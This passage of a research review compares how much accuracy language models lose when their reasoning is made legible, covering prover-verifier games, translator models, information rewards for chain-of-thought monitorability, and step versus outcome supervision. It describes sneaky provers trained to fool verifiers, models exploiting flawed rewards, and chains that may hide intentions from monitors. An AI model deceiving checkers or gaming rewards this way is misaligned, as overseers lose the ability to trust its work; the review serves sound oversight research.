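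In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show that such assumptions matter. They study Anil and colleagues' version of the game, which limits the kinds of strategy the players can use. They construct a case without those limits where a valid way of proving answers exists, but being in equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having found one. They also distinguish between average and worst-case error. A verifier trained on samples learns to be right on average, whereas soundness requires it to reject every wrong solution. The theorem is a good reason to try this kind of training, but only experiments can show whether the resulting solutions are easier to check.

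### Accurate solutions that people struggled to judge

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model with an outcome reward alone. The model had already learned from human-written mathematical derivations, so its early solutions were readable. As accuracy rose, the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct. Accuracy fell sharply at about 8,000 training steps, when the solutions reached the length limit.

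To measure legibility, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, got no feedback on their accuracy, and worked for at most four hours each. Each saw a balanced set of correct and wrong solutions from the starting model, from the outcome-trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from the helpful prover after different rounds. Excluding four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments.

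The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably. They were less accurate on the outcome-trained model's solutions and took longer to reach a correct judgment. OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

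Part of the decline may come from the length of the solutions. A contractor who can't finish reading in 45 seconds has to guess, a possibility mentioned in the instructions. Given five minutes, they might judge a long but orderly solution well. The experiment therefore measures how well people can check solutions quickly, and it may exaggerate how hard the solutions would be to check for an expert with more time.

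The choice of problems could also have affected the comparison. In each round, the researchers left out about a third of the problems because the sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. If they did this separately for each model, a more accurate model would have been left with harder problems and perhaps subtler mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds even though it too became more accurate.

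The contractors gave one verdict on each solution and, unlike people who label individual steps, did not have to locate errors. Their instructions were to judge the whole solution, but the program that graded the models checked only the final answer. If the same program supplied the answer key, it would have marked a contractor wrong for rejecting bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

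### The accuracy lost to legibility

By the end of checkability training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they judged the starting model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the outcome-trained one. This second gap, the legibility tax, is about 20 points on Kim and Lee's figures. The number is approximate because Kirchner and colleagues present the accuracies in charts. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's improvement as half of what training for correct answers alone achieved.

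The solutions became plain and repetitive. In the last round, the helpful prover's answer to the problem about Shawna's father gives Aliya's age, restates how Shawna's age relates to it, multiplies 3 by 3, and then does the same for the father's age. Each sentence makes one small claim that a reader can check against the problem.

Kirchner and colleagues measure a verifier's size by the computing power used in its initial training. Verifiers trained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's computing power gave similar results. With a verifier at 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were unreadable. One such solution to the problem about Shawna's father contains repeated promises to define "useful notations", switches from ages to dollars and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier this small may be unable to tell coherent solutions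 from nonsense, in which case training would not reward the prover for coherence.

A verifier as large as the prover failed in another way. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A simpler possibility is that a strong verifier can follow messy reasoning, so training puts less pressure on the prover to write clearly. The team tuned the training for only one verifier size, and better settings might have made the very small or very large verifier work.

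The verifiers became more robust at the sizes that worked. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, to attack them. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's computing power. Two of the three kinds of attack could fool a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. These tests cover only a few ways to search for convincing errors, so they do not establish soundness.

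The evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that human accuracy on them fell during training, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. The main study, which randomized the assignment of solutions, covers only the helpful prover and the models it was compared with.

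### Why the 20 points may not generalize

Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems, which they describe as relatively easy, with fairly standardized solutions. Harder mathematics could raise the tax if the best way to reach an answer is difficult to explain, or lower it if writing clearly helps the model avoid mistakes. The method also needs problems with known answers, because training the verifier and rewarding the prover both require checking which solutions are correct.

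Kirchner and colleagues' prover also had no private scratch work. It had to solve the problem and convince the verifier in the same text, so it couldn't try an approach, abandon it and then write up only what worked. For this reason, they say their estimate may be "overly pessimistic". They propose using one model to find the answer and another to turn its reasoning into a readable proof.

Training one network as both the helpful and the sneaky prover may have added to the accuracy loss. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest this was because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. If so, some of the 20-point loss comes from training the same network to write wrong answers, and using separate networks would avoid that part. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to test the verifiers, but do not report training a separate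 helpful prover.

The size of the tax also depends on when the outcome-trained model stops training. An earlier version would have been less accurate and easier to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this but know of no principled stopping point. A better comparison would plot each model's accuracy against how well humans can judge its solutions, at many points in training. This would show how much accuracy the outcome-trained model had gained by the time its solutions became harder to judge than the helpful prover's.

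Roytburg and colleagues offer some evidence from harder problems, though they did not train any models to be legible. They gave small models the opening part of a reasoning model's chain of thought and recorded whether the small models then reached the right answer. Averaging their results over openings of different lengths gives a score called transfer utility. The study tested 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, ranked 11th on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first.

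Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.36. That interval is too narrow for a sample of only 12 models, and the rank correlation based on the models' overall positions is only about −0.17. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the comparison supports the idea that accurate models can be hard for weaker ones to follow, but it doesn't show that making reasoning legible lowers accuracy. Transfer utility also involves no adversary, so a model could score well on it without being checkable in Kirchner and colleagues' sense.

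Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions of the game on code, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a program met its specification or contained a small inserted bug. Every version made the verifier somewhat more accurate than one trained alone. The largest improvements, about 11%, came from versions in which the verifier could exchange several messages with one or two provers, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' verifier could not ask questions. The result indicates that a prover can help with checking outside mathematics, but it gives no estimate of the tax because the prover did not write the programs.

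### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee implement the proposal for two models, starting by changing the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be correct on every problem, so a single wrong answer violates completeness even if the prover explains all its correct answers perfectly. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, and they use a separate solver for accuracy.

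The solver first trains with an outcome reward, and its weights are then fixed. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution clearly. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. A verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The translator and verifier train over several rounds, much as in the original game.

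The solver and translator started from Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee trained the models on 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K and tested them on another 1,024. They also ran their own version of the original game with the same models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 |
| Solver, trained for correct answers | 57.0 |
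| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3 |

The solver's and translator's scores differ by one test problem. The ordinary game ended 34.7 points below the solver, compared with a 20-point loss in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. However, Kim and Lee's version differs from the original in its models, prompts, learning algorithm and verifier training. It also gives the sneaky prover the correct answer. Kim and Lee stopped the game at the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The 34.7-point loss is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a well-tuned game.

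Their comparison changes two things. The ordinary prover has to be correct and checkable in one text, and it can't reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say the missing scratch work could have been another main cause of the tax. Letting the ordinary prover think privately first and rewarding only the final proof would test this. They leave that experiment for future work, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from splitting the task between two models.

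The translator's near-perfect accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with that answer, which it did on 99.8% of test problems. A model could score as well by writing anything at all and then copying the answer. The translator's text should instead be judged by whether it makes the answer easier to check.

Rewriting also takes computing power. If the translation is about as long as the original solution, the system generates roughly twice as much text. Measured as extra computing power, as in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, this would be a tax of about 100%, even though accuracy barely changes. The translations became shorter during training, so the actual figure may be lower.

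### Whether the translations are easier to check

Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first. This suggests that the verifier became harder to fool. They did not test the translations on people, so the results do not show that a person could judge the solutions more accurately.

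One of their printed examples gives reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The solver's own solution is already clear: it calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and 126, and answers 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that 42 books were borrowed on the first day and 126 on the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and answers 126. The two texts are almost the same up to the answer, and neither includes the addition that would show which answer is right.

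This is only one example, but it shows how a shorter solution can be harder to check. It also suggests that the translator may have had little to improve, because this solver still wrote in numbered steps and plain English, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' outcome-trained model became unintelligible. A stronger test would start with chains that people cannot follow and measure how much more accurately people judge the translations.

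People seem to prefer rewritten reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4o-mini summarize or explain R1's chains of thought for questions about the timing of events. Separate groups of 25 people rated each kind of text on a five-point scale. The typical rating for understanding the reasoning was 3.46 for the original chains, 4.55 for the summaries and 4.27 for the explanations. People also found the original chains more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries and 2.92 for the explanations.

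But the participants rated how the texts seemed to them and did not try to detect wrong answers. They gave the summaries 4.54 for having no major gaps and the original chains 3.33, although the prompt asked for summaries of fewer than 100 words, which would normally leave out much of a long chain. Evidently, a text can seem more complete after a model has removed most of it. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people can tell right solutions from wrong ones, which is a much better way to judge a translator.

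### What a translation leaves out

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. In ordinary usage, a faithful account of reasoning would have to describe how the solver reached its answer. They prompt the translator to use "the exact same reasoning", but the reward does not depend on whether it does. A translator could earn full reward by replacing the solver's argument with a simpler one that leads to the same answer.

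In Uesato and colleagues' example of the man who changes his face masks, the model reached the right answer, 12, by claiming that there are two days in a day. A translator given that solution could write that three outings with two masks each make six masks a day, and that two days make 12. A person checking the translation would correctly approve every step, but the solver would still write that a day contains two days, and its error would go uncorrected.

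Step supervision is meant to use the checker's labels to change how the model reasons. Kim and Lee's solver is fixed, so labels on a translation can teach the translator to write better explanations but can't change the solver. A developer could train the solver on the labels instead, but would first have to work out which part of the original reasoning each translated step came from. If the translator invented the argument, no such part exists, and the labels could reward or penalise the solver for steps it never took.

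The solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and a faithful translator has to justify those answers too. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles are then trying to trick the verifier. They try to discourage this by reversing the reward's sign when the solver is wrong, to make the most convincing translations lose the most. But a translation with a below-average score always earns −2. With their four translations per problem, the normalized score of the most convincing one cannot exceed about 1.73, so its penalty is always smaller than 2. The translator still earns more by making a wrong answer convincing than by leaving it unconvincing.

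The verifier is supposed to reject translations of wrong answers, and at equilibrium it always would. Kim and Lee do not report how often it accepted them in practice. That rate matters more to a user than the translator's accuracy, because it shows how often a polished explanation would lead a checker to trust a mistake.

A translation can still be useful to someone who only needs to know whether an answer is right, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility in terms of this kind of checking, and treat it as separate from explaining how the model reasoned. They also think leaving the solver's chain of thought alone is safer. Rewarding the chain for looking good could teach a model to hide its intentions, while an untouched chain might still reveal them to a monitor who can read it.

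The two results therefore apply to different kinds of oversight. Kim and Lee's experiment suggests that explanations can be made readable with almost no loss of accuracy if the solver's reasoning is unconstrained. The loss of about 20 points in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to step supervision, because their prover worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier judged. That result is still an imperfect guide, since the verifier scored whole solutions and the reward did not identify faulty steps.

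A stricter translator might narrow the gap. A judge like the one Zhang and colleagues used to match intermediate results could compare the solver's chain with its translation and penalise invented arguments. This would work only while some trusted model could still understand the original chain.

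## Rewards for other kinds of readability

A chain of thought can be in plain English and still leave out what a reader needs. In two papers, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded models for chains that contain more information about the final output. Accuracy held steady in one paper and fell by 5 to 11 points in the other, though those runs also changed other rewards. Other researchers have found that the chains that help weaker models most, or make the best training data, usually aren't the easiest to read.

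### Rewarding chains that predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from the needs of a monitor, meaning a model that reads a chain to predict something about the output. It might predict, for example, whether a program will work in general or only on the test cases. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the chain as well as the prompt. They prove that

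0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here X is the prompt, Z is the chain and Y is the property of interest. I is the conditional mutual information, which is how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows X. If I is 0.02, reading the chain can improve the monitor's accuracy by at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

Developers can't know in advance which property will matter, so the reward targets information about the whole output. It uses the group of answers that GRPO already samples for each question. For answer o_i with chain z_i, the estimate is

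I_i = log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [(1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k)]

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own chain. The second uses the average probability of the same output after each of the n chains in the group (n was 16). The training program divides the estimate by the output's length, multiplies it by a constant a, caps it at b, and adds it to the task reward.

Suppose four chains attempt the apple problem. Three lead to 9, which is right, and one leads to 8. Each chain makes its own answer 90% likely and the other answer 10% likely. The average probability of 9 is 0.7, so each right answer scores log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25. The average probability of 8 is 0.3, so the wrong answer scores log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. The wrong answer scores higher because the other chains make it unlikely. If all four chains led to 9, every score would be zero.

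The reward can therefore conflict with accuracy, but the cap limits how much. With the values used for mathematics problems (a = 3, b = 0.1), all four answers in the example would reach the cap and earn the same reward, 0.1.

The formula also doesn't require that a person can follow the chain. The probabilities come from the model being trained, so a shorthand that only this model understands could score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a second model could supply the probabilities, but they did not try it.

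### The "alignment tax" in the appendices

In two appendices, Anwar and colleagues tested whether the information reward carries an "alignment tax". They compared training on correctness alone with training that combined the information reward and a reward for genuinely correct output. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter one on hard problems from the BigMath collection. In both cases the information reward could lower accuracy, but careful tuning of a and b mostly offset the loss. The appendices show this in charts and don't state the size of the loss.

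Tuning matters because when the cap was too high, the small model's chains became very simple and it often failed to write any usable code. A developer with a new task would have to search for good settings again, so the accuracy loss after tuning is probably an optimistic estimate.

Another appendix does give numbers, but the runs it compares differ in more than one way. One set used a deliberately flawed task reward, which accepted programs that passed two visible tests but failed a hidden one, any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, or any formal statement that compiled in the proof language Lean. These runs also included a reward from a monitor. The table compares them with runs that rewarded only correct output. An exploit is an output that satisfies the flawed reward but is wrong.

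| Task | Accuracy, correctness reward only (%) | Accuracy, runs with information reward (%) | Difference | Exploits (%) | Relative chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 23.6 | 19.0 | −4.6 | 2.6 → 1.3 | 1.9 |
| MBPP | 78.3 | 71.2 | −7.1 | 7.0 → 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Lean | 34.1 | 23.3 | −10.8 | 7.2 → 25.8 | 5.1 |

On Lean, exploits rose by more than accuracy fell, so the flawed reward could account for the whole difference. On MBPP, the flawed reward could account for about 5 of the 7 points. BigMath is the best evidence of a real loss of accuracy, because accuracy fell even though exploits were rarer with the information reward. Before training, the model solved about 7% of a sample of 100 BigMath problems, so the 4.6-point drop is roughly 28% of the gain from training.

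Another set of runs kept the flawed reward and the monitor but replaced the information reward with a reward for chains of thought that led the monitor to the right verdict. Accuracy was 25.6% on BigMath, 79.3% on MBPP and 31.9% on Lean, close to the accuracy from training on correctness alone. This makes it more likely that the information reward caused the losses, although the replacement had the advantage of using labels that showed which outputs were exploits.

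It's hard to say how much readability improved in exchange for the lost accuracy. The researchers scored chains for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues. Legibility was almost 4 in every case. Coverage was much higher with the information reward than with the flawed task reward alone, at 3.3 against 2.1 on BigMath and 2.6 against 0.8 on MBPP. But models trained on the flawed reward alone produced exploits more than 95% of the time on these two tasks, and their chains seldom explained them. Models trained on correctness would be a fairer comparison, but the paper gives no coverage scores for them.

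Such comparisons can change greatly with the prompt. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 500 steps on the science questions of GPQA. It reached 81.6% with the information reward and 91.4% with the task reward, and the information reward brought no gain in legibility or coverage. When the prompt included an explanation that the evaluator rewards predictable answers, the model trained with the information reward reached 91.3%. It also wrote its answer into the chain at least twice in 55% of cases, up from 4%, which makes the answer easier to predict but doesn't make the reasoning more complete. Coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52.

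### Training on informativeness alone

A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), dropped the task reward and used the information reward in a separate stage after ordinary training. It made three changes to limit side effects.

To focus on the least informative chains, the training caps scores within each group at the 75th percentile, so making an already informative chain more informative adds no reward. It also penalizes the model for changing what it outputs after a given chain. If the original model would almost always answer 9 after a certain chain, the trained model should too. This discourages the model from giving familiar words private meanings. A limit, ε, sets how much change the training allows. The information reward applies only to the chain's tokens, and the penalty applies only to the output's tokens.

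They trained GPT-OSS-120B this way on GPQA questions. They also did this with compressed versions of the model, which they had first trained with a reward that penalized long responses whenever every sampled answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the AIME set combines the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
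|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Original, then trained with ε = 0.5 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| Original, then trained with ε = 1 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Compressed for 200 steps | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Compressed, then trained with ε = 0.5 | 44.8 | 76.7 | 60.4 |
| Compressed, then trained with ε = 1 | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |

The original model lost no measurable accuracy. The MMLU-Pro result is the most reliable because it covers more than 6,000 questions, while the 2.9-point gain on AIME amounts to less than two problems. However, the original model's chains already scored between 3.79 and 3.96 out of 4 on a combined measure of legibility and coverage, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a large improvement would affect accuracy.

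The compressed model had more room to recover because its combined score on GPQA had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. Anwar and colleagues report that training with ε = 1 recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. That would put the score near 3.66, but a later table in the same paper lists 3.47 for what appears to be the same model, perhaps from a separate round of grading. The accuracy figures are clearer and show improvement on every benchmark, so in this case more informative chains went with better answers.

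Some of the drawback of this training may have appeared as longer reasoning instead of lower accuracy. In a separate test on GPQA, the original model's chains averaged 71 sentences before training, 81 after training with ε = 0.5, and 115 with ε = 1. The larger budget, ε = 1, therefore produced about 60% more text for the same accuracy, and a developer would pay for the extra text on every question.

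Longer chains aren't always necessary, though. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared several ways of shortening chains of thought. Most made the chain a poorer guide to the model's answers on related questions, but some shortened it by 40% to 65% without doing so.

### Chains that help weaker models

Roytburg and colleagues measured a different kind of usefulness, transfer utility, which is the accuracy that small models reach when they continue a stronger model's chain. They also ranked their 12 models on how short their chains were, how little the chains repeated themselves and how rarely they backtracked. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

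| Model | Accuracy (%) | Shortness | Least repetition | Least backtracking | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The long, repetitive chains tended to help small models most. Across the 12 models, length and transfer utility had a correlation of 0.68. No model ranked in the top three on every measure.

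Some of this comes from how the researchers measured it. They cut every chain at fixed percentages of its length. Gemma-3-12B's chains averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716, so a small model shown the first 5% got about 34 tokens from one and 286 from the other. When the researchers adjusted for length statistically, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.73 with the old one, so length isn't the whole explanation.

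They also tested whether these chains are easier to check, which matters more for supervision. Small models read complete solutions to competition mathematics problems and judged whether each was correct. The researchers combined the share of wrong solutions caught and the share of flagged solutions that were wrong into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect checker. When another model had planted the errors, the checkers scored 0.93 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's chains and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On errors that the models had made themselves, the checkers scored 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's chains and 0.47 on those of GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate model but among the hardest to check for such errors.

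On graduate-level science questions, the link between transfer utility and checking disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Small models probably lack the facts to judge such answers, even when the reasoning is clear.

Existing step graders don't seem to favour chains that weaker models can use. The average step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a publicly available process reward model, had close to zero correlation with transfer utility. Training against such a grader might improve the steps without making them easier for a weaker checker to follow.

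### Fine-tuning on easier text

R1's chains scored well on transfer utility, but participants in a study by Bhambri and colleagues found them tiring to read. To test how well such chains work as training data, the researchers also fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,798 questions about the timing of events, then tested them on 950 more. Each model learned from one of four kinds of text: R1's original chains, summaries of those chains, explanations of them, or short traces in which a program had picked out the relevant facts.

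R1's chains produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, all except Qwen3-8B. People rated the program's traces highest, between 4.56 and 4.86 out of 5 on every question about interpretability, but those traces produced some of the least accurate models. The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training text for performance alone and write explanations for users separately. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the texts differed in length as well as readability. The summaries and the program's traces were short, so they gave the student model far less reasoning to imitate. R1's chains may have worked better because they were more complete, and people may have disliked them because they were long. A fairer test would rewrite R1's chains in clearer language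 while keeping every step. The models also learned by imitation, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

### What frontier models can show

Some commentators think that comparing the best available models already settles whether readable reasoning reduces accuracy. Anthropic's Claude models and most open models reason in fairly ordinary English, while OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". These commentators argue that if the readable models perform at least as well as the unreadable ones, reasoning in plain English can't reduce accuracy much. They see o3's odd phrases as a flaw in its training, since repeating a word several times hardly looks like an efficient way to think.

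Others reply that the readable models didn't become readable on their own. The documented case is R1, which DeepSeek deliberately fine-tuned on readable chains. Developers can also shape the text without meaning to. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some training of recent OpenAI models, the models that assigned rewards could see the chains of thought. It adds that Anthropic also accidentally graded chains while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A new model that starts from an older model's chains can inherit their style. Rewards for the final reply can also affect the chain of thought, because the same network writes both.

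Neither side can use such comparisons to measure how much readability lowers accuracy. That requires comparing a readable model with the same model trained without the constraint, and nobody outside the laboratory has seen the second one. Suppose one company's readable model scores 90% on a benchmark and a rival's unreadable model scores 88%. The readable model might have scored 95% without the constraint, in which case readability lowered its score by 5 points and its lead came from better data or more computing power. The published scores would be the same if it would have scored only 90% without the constraint, in which case readability made no difference.

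Outsiders often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a clear summary is no evidence that the reasoning itself was clear. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries.

The comparison shows only that models with readable reasoning can perform near the frontier. Any loss of accuracy from readability therefore can't be large enough to make a model uncompetitive, but it could still be several points.

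### Reasoning that the model does not write down

All of these measurements concern text, and models can do part of their reasoning inside the network without writing it. A readability reward applies only to the reasoning that the model writes out.

The written part appears to be becoming less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, according to which the model's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

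The accuracy a model can lose to a readability constraint also depends on how much the task relies on the chain. Anwar and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a chain before reinforcement learning. On MBPP, it solved 69.4% of tasks with a chain and 68.4% without. On BigMath, it solved 34% of problems within four attempts with a chain and 16% without. Making the chain harder to use could therefore lower this model's score by many points on BigMath but only about one on MBPP, at least until further training made it rely on the chain more.

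A small loss of accuracy could therefore mean either that the model reasons just as well in readable text or that it no longer needs the text to reach the answer. A strong model can solve the apple problem without writing anything, so requiring it to write clear English would not lower its accuracy, and the steps it wrote might have little to do with how it got 9. Researchers could tell these cases apart by reporting a third score, the model's accuracy with no chain. If that score is far below the other two, the model probably relies on the readable text to reach its answers.

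## Direct comparisons of step supervision with outcome supervision

The experiments so far measured how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning has to be readable. Step supervision also gives the model more precise feedback, which could make up for the loss. The most direct test is to train the same model once with step supervision and once with outcome supervision, then compare the results. Several research groups have done this on mathematics and logic, and in most of their comparisons the model trained with step rewards was at least as accurate as the one trained on final answers alone. However, these groups used problems that people already know how to solve.

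### Two early studies

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared step supervision with outcome supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems the model answers wrongly, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain a wrong step. To estimate trace error, people checked 200 solutions with correct answers per model.

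Some of the models imitated the dataset's human-written solutions, which counts as step supervision because people wrote every step. Others learned from final answers alone, by generating solutions and training on those that reached the right answer. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. A program then picked one, either by majority vote on the answer or by using a reward model.

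| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of human steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human steps | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
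| Imitation, then training against outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then training against process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Under majority vote, the two kinds of supervision gave almost the same final-answer error, but the model trained on final answers made many more reasoning errors. Confidence also predicted mistakes better in the models that had imitated human steps. When the system could decline the 30% of problems with the lowest confidence, final-answer error fell about fivefold for these models and threefold for the model trained on final answers.

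The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model, even though it was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. The results in the last two rows are too close to tell apart. The trace error of 3.8% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to object to a step.

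Lightman and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2023, using a stronger model based on GPT-4 and harder problems from the MATH dataset. They collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. For each of 500 test problems, each reward model chose one of 1,860 solutions. The process reward model's choice was correct on 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model's on 72.4%, while majority voting reached 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

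The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained the small models on identical solutions, changing only the kind of label. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They also gave better results than a version of outcome supervision in which the large model graded each whole solution and could reject one that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Part of the advantage must therefore come from labels that show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues call the result a "negative alignment tax" because the method they consider safer also performed better.

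### Why selection differs from training

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Selecting among finished solutions is a much easier task for a reward model than scoring solutions from a model being trained against it. Suppose one in 100,000 solutions contains a wrong argument that the reward model scores above any correct one. A search over 1,860 solutions would include such an argument on about 2% of problems. Reinforcement learning would make the argument more likely each time the model sampled it, and could eventually make it the model's usual answer.

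Selection also leaves the model's writing unchanged. Lightman and colleagues had already taught their model to write one step per line, so its solutions were orderly regardless of which reward model chose among them. The 5.8-point advantage therefore can't reflect any accuracy a model might lose by giving up an effective but unreadable way of reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model against step scores. They used a process reward model to choose the best of 96 candidate steps at each point in a solution, then trained the language model to imitate the resulting solutions. Greedy decoding shows the effect of training most clearly because it involves no selection among samples. With greedy decoding, final-answer error was 41.1% after imitation alone, 35.0% after further training on final answers, 34.4% after training against the process reward model and 31.2% after training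 against the outcome reward model.

By this measure, step scores did about as well as final answers but 3.2 points worse than the outcome reward model. The gap is weak evidence about readability because the process reward model had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, while the outcome reward model learned from 96 automatically graded solutions to each training problem.

### Three training comparisons from 2026

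More recent experiments use GRPO or a close variant and mainly change the reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K, with a step reward equal to the share of steps that match calculations in the reference solution. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained larger models on competition mathematics and had a language model judge the steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) used logic problems and a formal prover, a program that checks deductions mechanically.

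| Model | Task | Source of step labels | Accuracy, outcome reward (%) | Accuracy, step reward (%) | Quality of reasoning, outcome → step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | Match with reference solution | 53.8 | 63.7 | Valid chains: 40% → 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Language-model judge | 67.3 | 72.5 | No outcome-only figure |
| Qwen3-32B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Language-model judge | 72.3 | 75.8 | No outcome-only figure |
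| Qwen2.5-7B | ProverQA, hard | Formal prover | 91.3 | 93.0 | Correct and sound: 22.0% → 76.1% |
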